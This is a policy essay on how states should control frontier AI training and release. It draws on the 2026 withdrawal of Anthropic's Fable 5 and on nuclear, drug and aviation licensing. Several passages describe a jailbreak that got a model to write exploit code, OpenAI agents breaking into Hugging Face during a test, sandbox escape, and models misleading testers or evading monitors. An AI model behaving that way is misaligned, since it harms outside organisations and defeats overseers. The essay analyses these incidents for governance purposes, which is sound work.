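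Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

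Participation is voluntary. Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in that part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme will miss dangers if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short.

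### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once.

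Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, then found a narrower way past the safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the administration on 11 June. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, citing Politico, reports that senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

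At 1 p.m. on 12 June, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The government sent a formal letter at 5:21 p.m. without specific details of the national security concern, and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

The letter was an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everyone. A developer that already verified its customers' identities could have obeyed the same directive and kept serving Americans. Export controls are therefore an unreliable way to stop a domestic release.

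Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the withdrawal froze automated work mid-task and that companies hurried to switch to rivals, including cheaper Chinese models. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks harmful requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier stops Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable returned the next day.

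### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it began with a preview for a small group of partners and told officials who they were. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these events and quotes Altman calling the limited launch "bad news".

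The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It did not plan to publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would get the details, including the rules for the 30 days of access. Officials had also largely left open-source developers out of the preview, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

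### What officials knew

| Decision | What officials had to go on | How long it took | Effect of the government's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse wider access to Mythos, late April | Its hacking skill, and doubts about Anthropic's capacity | Not public | None reported |
| Withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Amazon's report | About a day from Jassy's warning | None reported; testing before launch had not stopped the release |
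| Hold back GPT-5.6, 26 June | OpenAI's plans and a preview of the model's abilities | Not public; clearance came 12 days later | Not public |
| Restore Fable 5, 30 June | Tests of the new safeguards | 18 days | Further fixes, according to a US official |

Government tests are known to have changed the outcome in only one of these cases, and accounts of it differ. Axios's *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official who said that CAISI and the NSA found Anthropic's first changes inadequate. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Both could be true, since safeguards can be strong overall and still have a gap that worries the NSA. The public can't check because the administration had told CAISI to pause its public reports, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's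 *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

The evidence for the withdrawal itself looks weak. Anthropic later found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model it tried could also reproduce the one exploit. If that is right, withdrawing Fable took very little away from attackers. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. The comparison also covers only what Amazon's researchers asked for, and an attacker might have got more out of the same technique.

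Officials also had a reason unrelated to how bad the jailbreak was. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that one official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. This is a reasonable argument for a short delay, but it would have been more useful before 9 June, when nobody yet depended on the model.

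Anthropic has since begun to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a technique by how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Had the scale existed, officials who had one day to decide could have asked how Amazon's finding scored. A government that relied on the scale would need to do its own scoring, because the companies drafting it also sell the models or invest in companies that do.

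### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration has created a de facto licensing system. It sees no single step as decisive, but says that together the steps let the president determine what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have it. It regards the treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, though it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate in itself.

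Officials' statements support much of this. They complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), although cooperation under the order is voluntary. One official told Axios that any future model above Mythos's level would have to go through the government before release, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

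The administration calls the framework voluntary, and legally it is. De Mooy (2026) explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that an executive order cannot create new mandatory rules or penalties unless it enforces powers that a statute already grants. A developer that declined to submit a model would not break any law.

Declining might still be unwise. Suppose that each day without sales costs a developer 1 unit, so that agreeing to a 12-day delay like GPT-5.6's costs 12. If the developer refuses, the government forces a 19-day withdrawal with probability s, which costs 19 in sales and another 11 in lost customers. Refusing costs 30s on average, so the developer does better to agree whenever s is above 40 per cent. After June, most developers would probably have estimated s to be higher than 40 per cent.

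The government can therefore use export law to stop a release, and the threat that it will do so makes companies wait for approval as they would under a licence. "De facto licensing" is a fair description of how it treated Anthropic and OpenAI that summer. However, two cases do not show how it would treat the whole industry, and it is unclear what would happen to a developer that refused and released its model anyway.

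A formal licence would at least come with rules. Transformer calls the June action the worst version of a licensing system, because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold and came after customers had the model. The administration's existing quarrel with Anthropic made its motives harder to judge. The Center for American Progress imagines a government that secretly gives one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would be unlikely to find out if it did. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) also objects that the criteria and the reasoning behind each result are secret.

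The government can keep the tests secret, so that developers can't train for them, and still publish the rules for using them. De Mooy points to export controls on encryption, under which officials for decades published the key length that required a licence but kept their assessment methods classified.

### Bills that would give the power a legal basis

No such bill had become law by the end of November, when Tam's *United States* described the federal approach as largely voluntary. Four proposals would let the government stop the use of a model. The table shows how each would apply to a model about to be released for the first time.

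| Proposal | Who could act | Main condition | Could it stop a first release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | A serious incident involving a covered system | Probably not |
| Senate draft of September | Federal government | An unsafe model | Yes |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | Yes |

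The FRONTIER Act's emergency order could apply to development and internal use as well as deployment (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026), which makes it the broadest of the four. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Trahan is rewriting the bill and may advance it without Representative Obernolte, her Republican co-author.

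The AI Kill Switch Act has a better-placed sponsor, since Representative Lieu will join the House Democratic leadership in January and wants the bill passed before then. It would fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it covers a system only if its training compute cost more than $100 million and the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Read literally, the revenue condition would exempt every new model, including Fable 5 on its third day.

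The Senate draft is less definite. Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators were discussing a duty of care in September. Under it, the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it is taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This would usefully put the burden of producing evidence on the company that has it. Stan reports that the draft would also override state AI laws, which may lose it the votes of Democrats who want states to remain free to pass stricter ones.

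Anthropic's draft would probably have prevented the June directive. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no AI incident disclosed so far has caused damage or deaths on the scale the draft requires. A judge could act on a foreseeable risk before any harm occurred, but a few software flaws that older models could also find would hardly have been enough. The draft protects companies from arbitrary orders, but its threshold leaves the government no way to delay a release while it investigates a suspected danger.

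Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse. Before reintroducing it, its sponsors could settle what the executive order leaves open. De Mooy proposes that the government publish which kinds of ability trigger a review, limit how long it can last, give written reasons, allow an appeal to another authority and report statistics every year. If the time ran out, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it.

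That default is sensible for a model that stays on the developer's own computers, because the developer can withdraw it later. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, a missed deadline would allow a release that can't be undone, so the developer should have to wait for a decision but be able to ask a judge to force one.

### The European Commission's power over the market

The European Commission has had a statutory power of this kind since 2 August 2026, when it began to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. A developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to put a model on the European market, but must notify it within two weeks of the model's training compute reaching the threshold for presumed systemic risk, or of learning that it will.

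The Commission can then ask for documents and evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so. This access can include the source code. If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before taking any of these steps, it may open a structured dialogue with the developer and make the developer's promises legally binding.

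In principle, this answers most of the complaints about the American action, because companies know which law applies, have a right to be heard and can challenge a decision in the EU's courts. But a dialogue and an evaluation would probably take weeks or months, while the American action took about a day from phone call to withdrawal. The Commission therefore seems better suited to a danger that builds up slowly than to a jailbreak that criminals are already using.

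The Commission's order would also apply only to the European market, so an attacker elsewhere could still use the model against a hospital in Lyon. The order would influence a developer mainly through lost income. That loss would be considerable for a company that sells worldwide, but it may not be enough to make the company redesign a model that most of its customers can still buy. The power does not clearly extend to a model the developer keeps for its own research, because the AI Act's duties largely depend on placing a model on the market.

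### What a decision at release does well

The main advantage is that officials can test the product people will use. At a checkpoint, the developer may not have finished the filters and monitoring, so a tester learns what the model can do but not how well the safeguards will restrain it. The dispute over Fable 5 was almost entirely about its safeguards, so officials could not have settled it before training or by measuring the underlying model's hacking ability, which Anthropic openly described as exceptional.

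The government can also approve a model for selected defenders first, so that they can repair software before attackers get the model. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in important systems, and defenders who have it fix 5 per cent of the remaining flaws each day. After a 12-day preview, the length of GPT-5.6's, about 540 flaws would remain (1,000 × 0.95^12). About 215 would remain after 30 days, and about 10 after 90 days. In this example, a 90-day preview would be much safer than a 12-day one, but the advantage depends on how quickly defenders can repair flaws.

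Under the executive order, the government's 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, so they do not count towards this head start. The order does not set the length of the partners' period. The developer and the government choose the partners together, and De Mooy says about 100 organisations had access without any published criteria for choosing them. A company outside the group has to defend itself without the tool its competitors are using.

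Refusing a model's release disrupts users much less than withdrawing the model later. Customers who waited 12 days for GPT-5.6 could keep using older models. Those who had built their work around Fable 5 lost it with no warning and no date for its return. The June case therefore supports reviewing models before release and reserving the power to withdraw them for dangers that the review missed.

### What a decision at release misses

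State control over release does not cover harm during training and internal use, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. The AI Kill Switch Act has the same gap, because it covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents inside structured tests. The break-in happened during a test of a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied, even though its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach.

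"Release" is also hard to define. About 50 organisations were using Mythos in April, before the executive order existed and without a public launch. If a law covers only general availability, a developer can still make a lot of money from a dangerous model by selling it to selected large customers. The executive order avoids this by placing the government's access before the model's release to the first outside partners. A statute should do the same, with an exception for outside testers.

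Thirty days may be too short to find the most worrying failures. That is enough time to attack a set of safeguards or repeat a developer's hacking tests, but Apollo Research's study of subversion by OpenAI's models takes four months. Unless officials gained access while the model was still in training, they will have to rely on the developer's records for anything that appears only in long use.

Officials who refuse a release late also face pressure to back down because the developer has already spent its money on the model. Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 were all back on course within 19 days. Without published test results, outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards had become good enough by then or officials gave in to the companies and their customers. Officials could resist the pressure better if they wrote down, before the developer applied, what result would lead them to refuse.

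Published weights pose the hardest problem. Anthropic could obey the June directive in under five hours because people used Fable on computers that the company or its partners controlled. If it had published the weights, foreign users could have kept running their copies, and anyone could have removed the safeguards. A review of such a model therefore has to happen before publication and test the model with its safeguards removed. Officials would learn almost nothing from the test that Fable eventually passed, because it was mostly about a classifier, which users could remove.

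A state also controls only the releases of companies within its reach. When Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable and switched to Chinese models, the US government had no say over how carefully those models had been tested. This weakens the case for blocking a model that is only slightly more dangerous than what foreign rivals already offer, but it matters much less for a model far ahead of theirs.

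### Whether a refusal at the end changes what comes before

Supporters of control at release can reply that it also affects earlier decisions. A developer that expects the state to block the release of a dangerous model has good reason to make its model safe from the start. Companies in Ottaviani and Wickelgren's economic model of merger control have a similar incentive.

The effect depends on whether the developer believes the state will refuse to release a model that fails its tests. Suppose a release would earn the developer 5, and more careful training would cut the chance of failing from 20 to 5 per cent. If the developer expects the state to refuse every model that fails, careful training is worth 0.15 × 5 = 0.75. If it expects the state to approve nine out of ten of them anyway, careful training is worth only 0.075. If the extra care costs 0.3, the developer would take it in the first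 case but not in the second.

On this view, the June directive had some value even if the evidence for it was weak. *The Once and Future Fable 2* argues that nobody can now dismiss a drastic intervention by saying the government would never do it. It also warns that a government without a well-prepared way to act may act anyway, and badly. The Center for AI Safety expects such interventions to become more common. It thinks a government willing to block a model for its hacking ability could also prohibit risky work inside companies, such as fully automating AI development.

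But a threat can also make companies more secretive. Fortune reports a warning that the directive could discourage laboratories from being open with the government about their models. Amazon's report led to the withdrawal of a product made by a company it had invested in, and researchers who find similar flaws may now hesitate to tell officials. A law could reduce this danger by protecting people who report flaws, and by letting developers that promptly report a flaw fix it under supervision before officials consider a withdrawal.

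The threat of refusal also influences only the conduct that officials will examine. Officials can learn from a finished model's answers whether its safeguards hold, but not whether a thief copied an early checkpoint or whether the model broke into someone's computers during training. The state could make the developer's conduct during training a condition of release, as in Smith's third design. Developers would then have to keep reliable records from the first day, and could be refused release if they had failed to report a serious breach. Even this condition would have little effect on a developer that mainly wants the model for its own research.

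The changes that followed the June directive fit this pattern. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work beside official testers, computing power for the tests, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. OpenAI showed officials GPT-5.6 before launch and accepted a delay. All of these changes concern finished or nearly finished models. The break-in at Hugging Face happened about a month after the directive, which may have been too soon for it to change how OpenAI ran its tests. But OpenAI was not asking to release anything then, so the state had no release to refuse.

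## Joining the decisions: lessons from nuclear power, medicines and aircraft

Nuclear power, medicines and aircraft all need several approvals before they reach the public. In each field, a serious failure has changed who decides what, and lawmakers could borrow one arrangement from each for a law on frontier AI.

### Reactors and tests written in advance

For decades, an American utility needed a permit to build a reactor and later a licence to operate it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) held a public hearing before it granted the construction permit, according to its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*. The utility later filed its final design and applied for the operating licence. Anyone whose interests the plant might affect could then ask for another hearing, but by that point the utility had usually spent most of the money for the plant.

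The Shoreham plant on Long Island is the best-known example of what can go wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power*, its owner completed it in 1984, more than ten years late, for $5.5 billion against an original budget of $75 million. In July 1985 the plant received a licence for tests at 5 per cent of full power. Meanwhile, New York State, Suffolk County and the town of Southampton had withdrawn their support because they believed nobody could safely evacuate the area after an accident. The NRC changed its rules to let utilities write their own evacuation plans, and in April 1989 it voted 4–0 to allow Shoreham to run at full power. By then, the owner had agreed to sell the plant to the state for $1 in exchange for a decade of rate increases.

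Shoreham never ran above 5 per cent of full power. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC OKs Plans to Dismantle Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant* (1992) gives the further cost of removing its radioactive material and dismantling it as $186 million.

The Shoreham nuclear plant was blocked by governments whose cooperation it needed, not by its regulator. They objected because of local roads and population, which they could have studied before construction began. The same could happen under an AI law that creates one decision-maker but leaves others able to block what it approves. The withdrawal of Fable 5, after government testers had already tried to break its safeguards, was a similar case. A law should therefore specify whose consent a developer needs, and require anyone whose objection doesn't depend on the finished model to raise it before training.

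In 1989, the NRC added a combined licence, which permits construction and sets out the tests the finished plant must pass. The rule now in force, eCFR's *Operation under a combined license*, requires the NRC to announce the planned operation at least 180 days before the utility loads fuel. Opponents then have 60 days to ask for a hearing. They must show at the outset that the plant has failed or will fail one of the tests, and that the failure would endanger the public. The NRC may let the plant run during the hearing if it finds that the public will be adequately protected. Even then, the plant may not operate until the NRC finds that it has passed the tests.

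Units 3 and 4 at Vogtle, in Georgia, were the first plants to complete this process. Nist and Lopez-Santiago (2024), in *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report*, found that the NRC gave permission to operate only about a week after the utility notified it that all the tests were complete. The report is the NRC's assessment of its own work, but it suggests that a regulator can decide quickly at the end if it has inspected throughout and agreed the tests in advance.

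The tests were fixed in advance, but they still changed. *Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation*, a presentation by Roberts, the Vogtle manager responsible for the tests, reports that Unit 3 had 875 tests when the NRC issued the licence in 2012 and 398 after ten years of approved changes. Some tests had been hard to apply because their criteria were too restrictive or used undefined terms, which took up time on both sides, according to Nist and Lopez-Santiago. The NRC could also change the licence quickly when it had to. During Unit 3's start-up, it approved one amendment in three days instead of the expected month, according to *What the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Got Right at Vogtle 3*, a favourable account from the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute.

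The utility's lawyer pointed out that the NRC's experience at Vogtle included no evidentiary hearings, so nobody knows how the narrow hearing would work in a serious dispute. The combined licence did not prevent waste either. The owner of two similar reactors at V.C. Summer in South Carolina cancelled them during construction.

The main legal objection to the combined licence was that a plant could pass every test and still be unsafe. Environmental Law Reporter's *Nuclear Info. Resource Serv. v. NRC* summarises a ruling in which judges agreed and held that the public must be able to raise important problems discovered after licensing. The full appeals court overturned that ruling in 1992, and Congress then wrote the narrow hearing into law. Opponents can still petition the NRC to change a licence, but the plant may load fuel and operate unless the NRC makes an order effective immediately.

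For AI, the judges' worry is more serious. A reactor's designers know what it is supposed to do, so inspectors can compare the plant with the approved design. Nobody can write a comparable description of a model's abilities before training, and the most dangerous ability may be one that no test on the list covers. A list of tests in a training permit is still useful, as long as the permit expires if the model turns out much more capable than forecast.

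A reactor is also harmless until somebody loads the fuel, so the regulator can make its final decision just before then. A model can break into other people's computers long before its developer asks to release it. Regulators also learn from inspecting the first reactor of a design. NRC inspectors spent 29 per cent more hours than planned on the tests at Unit 3 but 32 per cent fewer than planned at Unit 4, which has the same design. Successive frontier models differ too much for an agency to count on that saving.

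Nuclear licensing procedure is also far too slow for a training run. President Trump has ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months (POWER, *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation*, 2026). Under hearing rules published in November, the NRC expects most contested cases to take about 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest just under six (National Law Review, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). A developer could train and replace a model in that time. Mark and Scher, who use reactor licensing as one of their models for AI in *Governing AI R&D* (2025), see this mismatch in speed as one of the largest obstacles to approval regulation.

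### Drug trials and permission for the next step

American drug law once controlled only the decision to sell. Under the 1938 act, a company could market a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within a set period. *Certified Safe* recounts that to block thalidomide, which turned out to cause birth defects, FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey had to keep finding the application incomplete, because each new filing restarted that period.

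Thalidomide caused 17 abnormal births in the United States, although it never went on sale there. The manufacturer had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called trials, which needed no permission at the time, and some women got the drug abroad. A state that decides only on release can decide correctly and still fail to protect people who are exposed to the product earlier. In 1962, Congress ended the rule that a drug was approved if the FDA did not object, and the FDA then began to control human trials as well.

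Before giving a new drug to people for the first time, a company sends the FDA its animal results, manufacturing details and a plan for the trial. The company may begin the trial after 30 days unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold. The FDA can impose one if the trial would expose volunteers to an unreasonable risk, or if the company has not supplied enough information to judge the risk. After a hold, the company sends a full response and the FDA has 30 days to answer, but the trial cannot begin until the FDA agrees, even if the FDA misses that deadline.

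At the start of human trials, neither side knows much about whether the drug will succeed. The rates in the middle column come from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, a study by the industry group BIO and two partners. Multiplying them gives the chance of eventual approval from each point.

| Stage the drug has reached | Moves on to the next stage | Eventually wins approval |
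|---|---|---|
| Phase I: first tests in people, mainly for safety | 52.0% | 7.9% |
| Phase II: first tests of whether it works | 28.9% | 15% |
| Phase III: large trials | 57.8% | 52% |
| Application to sell | 90.6% | 91% |

Before a drug trial, the FDA asks whether the trial is safe enough for the volunteers. It doesn't require that the drug be likely to win approval, because that would rule out almost all trials. A state could regulate AI training the same way, by asking whether the next stretch of training is safe in the environment where it will run, without predicting whether the final model will be fit for release.

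The comparison is limited because many drugs fail when they don't work or the company loses interest, so the 7.9 per cent measures uncertainty about a drug's value as much as about its danger. Early safety forecasts can also be badly wrong. In 2006, six healthy volunteers in London took an antibody called TGN1412, one after another in a single morning, at a dose 500 times smaller than one that had been safe in animals. All six suffered organ failure. European regulators now advise giving a new drug to one volunteer first. AI developers could do the same in their riskiest tests by starting with one agent. OpenAI had some 1,200 agents running in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

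Large trials often have a data monitoring committee, a group of independent doctors and statisticians who see the results while the trial is under way, when the company's own staff usually cannot. The committee can recommend stopping the trial, but the company decides. In December 2006, the committee for a trial of the heart drug torcetrapib in about 15,000 patients counted 82 deaths among those taking the drug and 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer, the drug's developer, stopped the trial at once.

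Committees have to correct for looking at the results repeatedly. If a drug has no effect, applying the usual 5 per cent test once gives a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, but applying it at five evenly spaced points raises the chance of at least one to about 14 per cent. Statisticians therefore set stricter limits for each look, particularly the early ones, and write them down before the trial begins. The committee can still depart from them when patients are being harmed.

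The best arrangement to take from medicine is an outside group that sees results during training, applies limits written in advance and has no stake in whether training finishes. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI do part of this job, but they have no such limits to apply, and they work under contract to the companies they examine.

A model in training differs from a drug in ways that make the committee's work harder. RL changes the model from one checkpoint to the next, while a drug's molecule stays the same from Phase I to Phase III. Unlike a drug, a model may also be able to tell that it is being tested. Volunteers in a drug trial agree to the risk, but the organisations that OpenAI's agents attacked did not. A drug trial's committee can compare thousands of volunteers with a control group, but there is usually only one copy of a large training run to study.

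### Manufacturers that check their own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs but has too few engineers to check every part, so it authorises manufacturers to appoint employees who make many of the checks. These employees represent the FAA in this work, but the manufacturer pays them. An AI regulator would be tempted to do the same, because the people who best understand a frontier training run already work for the developer.

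*Certified Safe* models its training permit on the FAA's procedure and supports that choice by citing two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and its publication in 2024. That figure predates the collision near Washington in January 2025 that killed 67 people. It also excludes the 346 people killed in Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, because those crashes happened abroad, although the FAA had certified the aircraft's design.

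In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. After its early safety analysis, Boeing had increased the most that MCAS could move the tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. A review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. It also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its employees who acted for the FAA.

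The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator in 2012, and had considered the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond within four seconds. Several of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew of the test, but none told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39 per cent of respondents said they felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

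The committee also criticised the FAA for its response to the first crash. The agency estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying, and the second crash came just over four months after the first. The FAA had the power to ground the aircraft and good evidence for doing so, but withdrawing a product that airlines depended on was a much harder decision than refusing to certify it.

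Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA now approves each manufacturer's employee who acts for it and assigns its own advisers to them. Supervisors who interfere with these employees face penalties. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical features and later changes to them. The FAA must check assumptions about how people will react before it delegates decisions on critical systems. An expert panel set up under the act reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, because managers could still influence the employees' pay and ranking for layoffs.

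An AI law could borrow this reformed delegation. Developers' employees could check that logs are complete, that sandboxes match the approved settings and that staff ran the required tests. The state would approve and protect those employees, and would still make any decision about a new kind of ability or a change in how the model acts. Protection matters because, whatever its reasons, OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked with outsiders on the Hugging Face report.

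Delegation works in aviation partly because engineers agree on what to check, such as how much load a wing must bear, and how to measure it. There is no agreed way to show that an AI model won't evade its monitors. Investigators can also examine the wreckage after a crash, whereas a model that has misled its testers may leave little sign that anything went wrong.

### Three ways to combine the decisions

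The five criteria set out earlier do not support giving all three decisions to one holder, so a law will have to combine decisions made by different holders. In the first design below, a licence modelled on the nuclear combined licence, the state approves the start of training, and the developer applies the licence's tests at checkpoints and before release. In the second, the developer makes every ordinary decision, but the decision returns to the state if certain events, specified in advance, occur. In the third, the state decides whether training starts and whether the model is released, and an independent monitor decides at checkpoints whether training continues.

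All three decisions need a rule for when officials miss a deadline, and the right default depends on what the officials already know. Before an ordinary run with good security, serious harm is probably too unlikely to justify leaving the chips idle, so training should start if officials haven't responded in time. After a model has escaped its sandbox, the danger is greater, so the run should stay stopped until they respond. The FDA's rules for clinical trials follow the same pattern.

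The table applies this reasoning. The periods are suggestions for runs that last weeks or months.

| | Licence with preset tests | Developer control with triggers | State at both ends, monitor between |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A new start beyond the compute or abilities already cleared | A breach of containment, theft of a checkpoint, or a test score above a fixed limit | A new start, each scheduled checkpoint, and first use outside the developer |
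| **Deadline** | State decides within 60 days of a complete application | Developer stops at once and reports within 24 hours; state decides within 10 days | State has 60 days at the start and 30 at release; monitor has 3 days at a checkpoint |
| **If nobody decides** | Training starts under strict published conditions | The run stays stopped | Start: as under the licence. Checkpoint: training continues to the next one. Release: the developer may sell access but not publish the weights |
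| **Appeal** | To a judge, who rules within 14 days; a refused run waits | To a judge, who can also order an overdue decision; the run stays stopped | To a review panel and then a judge; any hold remains in force |
| **Restart** | Developer restarts after the model passes the preset test and the state has the result | Only with the state's written agreement; it must answer within 10 days | Monitor can lift its own 48-hour hold; only the state can lift a longer one |

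A **licence with preset tests** leaves officials the least to do once training has begun. It gives the developer more power than nuclear law gives a utility, because the developer decides whether the model has passed. The state would have to audit some of the developer's results and repeat the most important tests.

The licence should also end automatically if a checkpoint beats the developer's forecast by more than a set margin, even if the model has passed every safety test on the list. The developer would then have to apply again. Mark and Scher advise regulators to define exactly what a developer is entitled to and from when. A licence that covers training only within that margin would do this, and would make it harder to argue that the state had taken away a right to finish the run.

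Under developer control with triggers, a model that never set off a trigger would go from plan to release without an official decision. The developer would have to tell the state about a planned run, but the state could refuse it only if an earlier trigger was still unresolved. This suits a state with few experts, because its experts would spend their time on the runs with evidence of trouble.

The limits are hard to set. If a safe model has a 2 per cent chance of exceeding a limit by accident at each of ten checkpoints, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during the run is about 18 per cent. Reducing that to 5 per cent requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.5 per cent at each checkpoint, which means setting the limit higher and missing more of the dangerous models. As in a drug trial, the law should set the acceptable false-alarm rate for the whole run,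 not for each test.

Triggers can also penalise careful developers, because a company that tests often and thoroughly will find more problems and stop more often than one that tests as little as the law allows. One of Fist and colleagues' criteria for any AI policy is that it should not systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories. The law would therefore need to set a minimum number and quality of tests, and treat a breach that outsiders discover more severely than one the developer reports.

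**State decisions on training and release, with monitoring in between.** Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes both state decisions. Regulators could decide on release after independent tests, and require more tests or safeguards if the results were not good enough. Governments could enforce the scheme by limiting which companies may accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. Auditors could detect undeclared training runs by sending messages to randomly selected chips in data centres, without seeing what the chips were computing.

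The monitor would do the work of a drug trial's committee, with the added power to impose a short hold. It could be public or private. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise and oversee several private bodies that certify developers. Developers would join voluntarily and in return get protection from lawsuits over what their customers do with the models. Ball wants the bodies to compete because nobody yet knows which approach works best.

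Competition could improve the certifiers' methods, but a developer that chooses its own certifier will be tempted to choose a lenient one. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, but it would be simpler for the state to assign the certifiers and pay them from a levy on the industry. The protection from lawsuits is hard to justify for a developer that could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

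This design gives the best protection if everyone does their job, but it needs the most experts and creates the most opportunities for delay. The state also needs published standards before it begins. In June 2026, Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argued that officials who had no standard for a safe release would refuse every request, because nothing could reassure them.

### How each design could fail

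A scheme that works badly can look normal from outside, because models still get trained and officials still sign forms. The law should therefore require records that would reveal the likely failures.

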